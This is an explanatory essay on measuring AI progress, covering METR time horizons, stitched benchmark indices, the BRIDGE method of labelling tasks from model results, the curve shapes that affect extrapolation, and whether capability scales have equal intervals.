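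A model might be able to write tasks that it can't solve. It could plant several interacting faults in a large piece of working software and record them to give the scoring program a known answer. Finding the faults could be much harder than planting them. But a model may tend to plant the kinds of fault that it and closely related models are best at finding, which would overstate those models' time horizons. METR could test for this by comparing models' success rates on AI-written and human-written tasks that take people equally long.

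Eliminating the cost of writing tasks would save a smaller share of the total as tasks got longer. If writing costs $20,000 per task, eliminating it would cut the combined cost of writing and baselines by 45% for a 40-hour task but only 9% for a 320-hour one. Almost all of the remaining money would pay people to do the tasks, so making a suite of very long tasks much cheaper would require another way to establish their difficulty.

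## Scaling agent tasks by model results instead of human time

Researchers can also measure a task's difficulty by which models can do it. A stitched index already does this for whole benchmarks, and the same statistics work for single agent tasks. Human times are then needed only for a sample of tasks, to show roughly how many hours each level of difficulty represents. A new task needs no human baseline as long as models of known ability have tried it.

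### Difficulty from models, labels from people

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) combined METR's original 170 tasks with tasks from SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), GDPval (professional work from 44 occupations) and Cybench (computer security challenges). It used the same logistic curve as the ECI to fit an ability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each task. About half of the possible model-task pairs had results.

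They then compared the fitted difficulties of METR's tasks with the human times and found a roughly straight line:

ln(human time) = 0.82 × difficulty + constant

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies human time by about 2.26. The fitted line accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time.

Suppose nobody has timed a new task, but a model with an ability of 2 passes it 27% of the time and a model with an ability of 4 passes it 73% of the time. With a slope of 1, the task's difficulty is 3. If tasks with a difficulty of 0 take people 30 minutes, and each additional point of difficulty multiplies that time by 2.26, the new task's estimated human time is 30 × 2.26³ minutes, or about 5.8 hours. A model with an ability of 3 should pass tasks of that difficulty half the time, so its time horizon is about 5.8 hours.

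Liu and colleagues checked the labels against human times that they had not used in the fit. On Cybench, 92% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the time people took to first solve the challenge. Two language models overestimated these times when working from the task descriptions. The 92% figure looks much better than the result for METR's expert estimates, of which 80% fell within a factor of four, but the Cybench test was easier because it left out every challenge that no model had solved. The predictions also had an R² of only 0.45, which, given their small errors, suggests that the remaining challenges took people fairly similar times.

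The predictions for MLE-bench also look sensible, but they are weaker evidence. The predicted time was shorter for submitting a valid entry to a competition than for winning a medal. Winning a medal requires a valid entry, so the models' results could hardly have produced the opposite order.

#### Which way to fit the line

Using these labels, Liu and colleagues found that time horizons doubled about every six months and that the best model had reached about two hours. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, which Liu and colleagues rank ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, was almost five hours.

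Part of this gap may come from the direction in which Liu and colleagues fitted the line. They predict human time from difficulty, while Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalysed METR's 228 newer tasks, predict difficulty from human time and then invert the curve. With perfect data, both methods would give the same answer. With an R² of 0.81, predicting human time from difficulty puts every horizon 19% closer to the average task length, measured in doublings, than the other method does. If the average task takes ten minutes, a five-hour horizon becomes 2.6 hours. A doubling time of 4.9 months becomes six months.

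The first direction is better for estimating how long an untimed task would take a person, because tasks are often unusually difficult for reasons other than length. The second is better for time horizons, which are based on how often a model succeeds on tasks of a given length. Getting both estimates requires fitting both lines.

#### What a new task still needs

The mixed method saves most of the money METR would spend on timing people, but it brings back the floor problem, because model results don't show how hard a task is when every model fails it. Liu and colleagues dropped the unsolved Cybench challenges for this reason. The mixed method is therefore more useful for adding tasks at difficulties models have already reached than for extending the scale upwards.

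Like a stitched index, it is also sensitive to the choice of tasks. Ho and colleagues' index ranked Gemini 3 Pro first, while Liu and colleagues ranked Claude Opus 4.5 above it. They think the rankings probably differ because the benchmarks do.

### Tasks that are easy for people and hard for models

A label taken from one kind of work can be badly wrong for another. A model with an eight-hour horizon in software has a horizon of only about 5 to 12 minutes on the screen-based tasks described earlier. If this model passed a ten-minute screen task half the time, the mixed method would label that task "eight hours".

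Timing a few people on screen tasks would expose the mistake, so each new field needs some of its own human baselines. Even then, the labels work only if length predicts difficulty within the field. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found only a weak relationship between the two for questions about videos, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same across a wide range of paid work. Researchers could still rank those tasks by model results but would have no good way to express the ranking in hours.

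The reverse approach puts people on the benchmark scale as test-takers. The independent four-ability version of the ECI, described earlier, did this for groups ranging from average people to committees of experts. It needed more than one ability because people and models find different tests hard. Most people do very well on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles and score near chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

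If people score above 50% on ARC-AGI and below 50% on GPQA, their ability must lie above the difficulty of ARC-AGI and below that of GPQA, so GPQA is the harder test. For models with the opposite pattern, ARC-AGI is the harder test. A one-ability scale can't represent both patterns because it gives each benchmark only one difficulty.

With four abilities, the comparison with people depends on the subject:

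| Ability | Best models in late August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group |
| Agentic work | About level with skilled generalists |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, but below experts |
| Older question-answering tests | Unclear, because no leading model had taken them |

The models' lead in science probably reflects breadth of knowledge more than the ability to do research. On a chemistry test, experts scored 43% and the best model 81%, but nearly every model since 2023 also came out above the experts in science. The human position on agentic work is based on only a few human measurements.

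The four-ability fit also depended heavily on its assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and without further constraints repeated runs settled on different sets of abilities. The fit therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that a new release in a model family is usually better than the last. Even so, in the four runs that settled on a second solution, the best models were below average people on abstract puzzles. The evidence that people and models find different tests hard is much stronger than the evidence for any date at which models overtake a particular group.

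### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty

Even within software, equal increases in human time don't always mean equal increases in task difficulty. Researchers can see this by fitting a difficulty for each task from model results and plotting the difficulties against the human times.

Nguyen and Fithian used results from 26 models. In their most detailed version, a task's difficulty has three parts. One depends on how long the task takes humans, one is shared by its family of similar tasks, and one is specific to the task. The first part follows a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. As human time increases, the curve can rise at varying rates but can't fall.

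The results show why each task needs its own difficulty estimate. If only length mattered and every run were independent, a model would either pass every attempt or fail every attempt on about 60% of tasks, but the actual share is 83%. The data therefore contain much less independent evidence than the number of runs suggests, and Nguyen and Fithian also had to account for the tendency of a model's runs on the same task to agree.

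#### What the flat stretch does to horizons

The spline has the shape described earlier, nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Suppose, for example, that the log-odds of success fall by 0.1 per doubling of task length between two and 30 minutes, and by 0.6 per doubling elsewhere. A gain of 0.39 in log-odds would then move a model from a two-minute horizon to a 30-minute one. The same gain would move a model with a one-hour horizon to only about 1 hour 34 minutes.

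If each new model gained 0.6, successive horizons would be 1 minute, 2 minutes, 38 minutes, 1 hour 16 minutes and 2 hours 33 minutes. The jump from 2 to 38 minutes would look like a breakthrough, even though the model's gain was the same as the others'.

Success rates on fixed tasks show the size of such a leap better. With the same slopes, a model with a four-minute horizon passes 50% of four-minute tasks, and a model with a 15-minute horizon passes about 55%. If difficulty had risen at the usual rate, the stronger model would pass 76%.

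The correction matters most for models from around the time of GPT-4. Nguyen and Fithian examined six models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. METR had thought it fairly unlikely that separating a task's difficulty for models from the time it takes humans would change the results that much. This expectation held for the strongest models, whose old and new curves nearly coincide.

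METR's published horizons track ability better than the corrected horizons do. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates to match METR's chart, the two agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's straight line doesn't reflect the flat stretch, so a model's position depends on its results across the whole suite. For a model in the flat stretch, METR's figure can be wrong as a task length but still measure ability well. The overall trend is therefore more reliable than the individual horizons from that period.

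#### What it does to extrapolation

The line may not stay straight beyond 30 hours, where TH1.1 ends. Suppose ability keeps growing at the pace that now doubles horizons every 3.6 months. If each doubling of task length beyond 30 hours adds only half as much difficulty as before, horizons will double every 1.8 months, or every 7.2 months if it adds twice as much. Neither change would mean that AI progress had sped up or slowed down.

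Nguyen and Fithian warn that the usual checks on a straight-line fit would not detect such a bend. A plot of task difficulty against human time would show it, but only if the plot included long tasks that some models pass and others fail, with reliable human times for them. If METR estimated the new tasks' human times from the old line between difficulty and time, the plot would look straight whether or not the true relationship bends.

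#### Two meanings of 80% reliability

Fitting individual task difficulties also helps explain the dispute over 80% horizons. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours, and its log-odds of success on tasks of typical difficulty fall by 0.9 each time task length doubles. It should pass 80% of attempts at typical tasks that are 2 hours 45 minutes long. But if difficulty varies between tasks of the same length, with a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, the model's 80% horizon across all tasks is only about 1 hour 26 minutes.

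Nguyen and Fithian average over this variation, which suits someone who gives a model a mix of tasks. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes a much larger correction to METR's 80% horizons, but finds that the correction moves forecasts by no more than about a year because it lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope.

### When no person can finish the task

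Tasks that people can't do eventually limit both labels and horizons. METR measures a task's length from successful attempts, so a task that nobody completes has no measured length. An expert can still estimate the length if the task is only too expensive or tedious for people to finish, but not if no person could succeed in any amount of time.

*The "Length" of "Horizons"* argues that some difficulties, such as discovering the laws of electromagnetism, may not fit any common unit of time. A routine programming project that took a thousand hours would probably take about as long on a second attempt, but a search for a new idea that took a thousand hours might take ten times as long the second time or never succeed.

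| Method | A task that every model fails | A task that no person can finish |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Human time places it | No measured length |
| Stitched index | Only a rough lower limit on difficulty | Model results place it, if some models succeed |
| Mixed method | Only a rough lower limit on difficulty | Model results place it, but the label in hours is extrapolated |

An extrapolated label can still look precise. On the scale that Liu and colleagues fitted, a task four units harder than a 30-hour task would get a label of about 783 hours, or nearly 20 working weeks. If nobody has done such a task, the number means only that the difficulty gap between it and a 30-hour task is the same as the gap between a 30-hour task and a 69-minute one. Describing the task as "four units harder than a 30-hour task" would be more honest, though less vivid.

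Scales based on model results can still be used for tasks that no person could solve, as long as the answers can be checked, which a program may be able to do. These scales also need some models to succeed and others to fail, so they can't rate tasks that are too hard for every model.

A scale based on model results instead of human time has no outside unit. Yang and colleagues partly make up for this in their robot study, which uses no human times, by matching each control system to a task at its level. The best system of 2022 was at the level of putting an apple in a drawer, and the best of October 2026 was at the level of pouring balls into a vase. They also express the gap as odds. The newer system is about 18 times as capable, meaning that its odds of success on any given task are about 18 times as high. On a task that the older system passes half the time, the newer one should succeed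 about 95% of the time.

Example tasks work well when readers can judge their difficulty. Most people have some idea of how hard it is to pour balls into a vase. The odds would still be meaningful for a research problem that no human expert can solve, but most readers would learn very little from the example.

### Whether any scale has equal steps

Lewis argues that no capability scale has equal intervals, which is an objection to saying that one model is 18 times as capable as another. His argument goes further than the problem of floors and ceilings.

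On a stitched index, the size of each step depends on the assumed curve. The logistic curve makes the step from 27% to 50% half as large as the step from 50% to 88%. Another curve might fit the scores equally well and give different steps, as the straight line did in the earlier worked example. Lewis accepts that this is a fairly minor problem. Replacing the ECI with a simple ranking of models would barely change the broad picture, since the two correlate at about 0.97.

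His more serious worry is that people design benchmarks around the models they want to compare. If progress slows but each new benchmark separates models over a narrower range of ability, smaller gains would take models from low scores to high ones, and raw scores could climb as quickly as before. A joint fit can detect the slowdown only by assuming that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape, differing only in position and slope. Without that assumption, the scores rank the models but don't show how far apart they are.

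Whether progress looks linear or exponential can depend on the choice of units. Yang and colleagues found that robot systems improved by about 171 points a year on an Elo scale like the one used for chess, which is linear growth. They also describe this as capability multiplying by 2.7 every year, which is exponential growth. Both descriptions predict the same scores on every task, so no experiment could support one over the other.

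Time horizons have the same ambiguity. The horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to hours, this step would be larger than all the progress before it. On a logarithmic scale, it is about 1.3 doublings, which is large but not extraordinary.

The best reply is that odds of success are a real unit, though not one of intelligence. Lewis grants that doubling a player's strength in a game can mean doubling the odds of winning against any opponent. The model that Nguyen and Fithian fitted treats tasks as opponents, so a given gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. That constant factor is still an assumption, but data can count against it. Giving each AI model its own slope, which drops the assumption, generally made predictions for METR's tasks worse.

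This defence works less well for the ECI, whose benchmarks have different slopes. A ten-point rise in the index multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about eight on ARC-AGI but only by about two on WeirdML. The defence would also be weaker if METR's suite included a wider mix of work, since Liu and colleagues found steeper slopes on METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified than on MLE-bench and GDPval.

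Lewis would answer that odds on test tasks are not the same as capability. A model that beats another on coding problems 99.9% of the time is not 1,000 times better at coding. He is right, and choosing a different curve won't change that. But many practical questions don't need a unit of general capability. For example, finding out when a model will pass half of all 30-hour tasks requires only a fixed set of tasks and a count of successes.

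A claim that progress is speeding up requires a scale with equal steps, and people can choose which steps to count as equal to suit their purpose. Suppose the best model passes 50% of a fixed set of four-hour tasks one year, 80% the next and 94% the year after. Its odds of success have risen about fourfold each year, so progress is steady on that measure. But a company that pays someone to redo every failed task would see progress slowing, because the first improvement leaves it 30 fewer tasks to redo per hundred and the second only 14 fewer.
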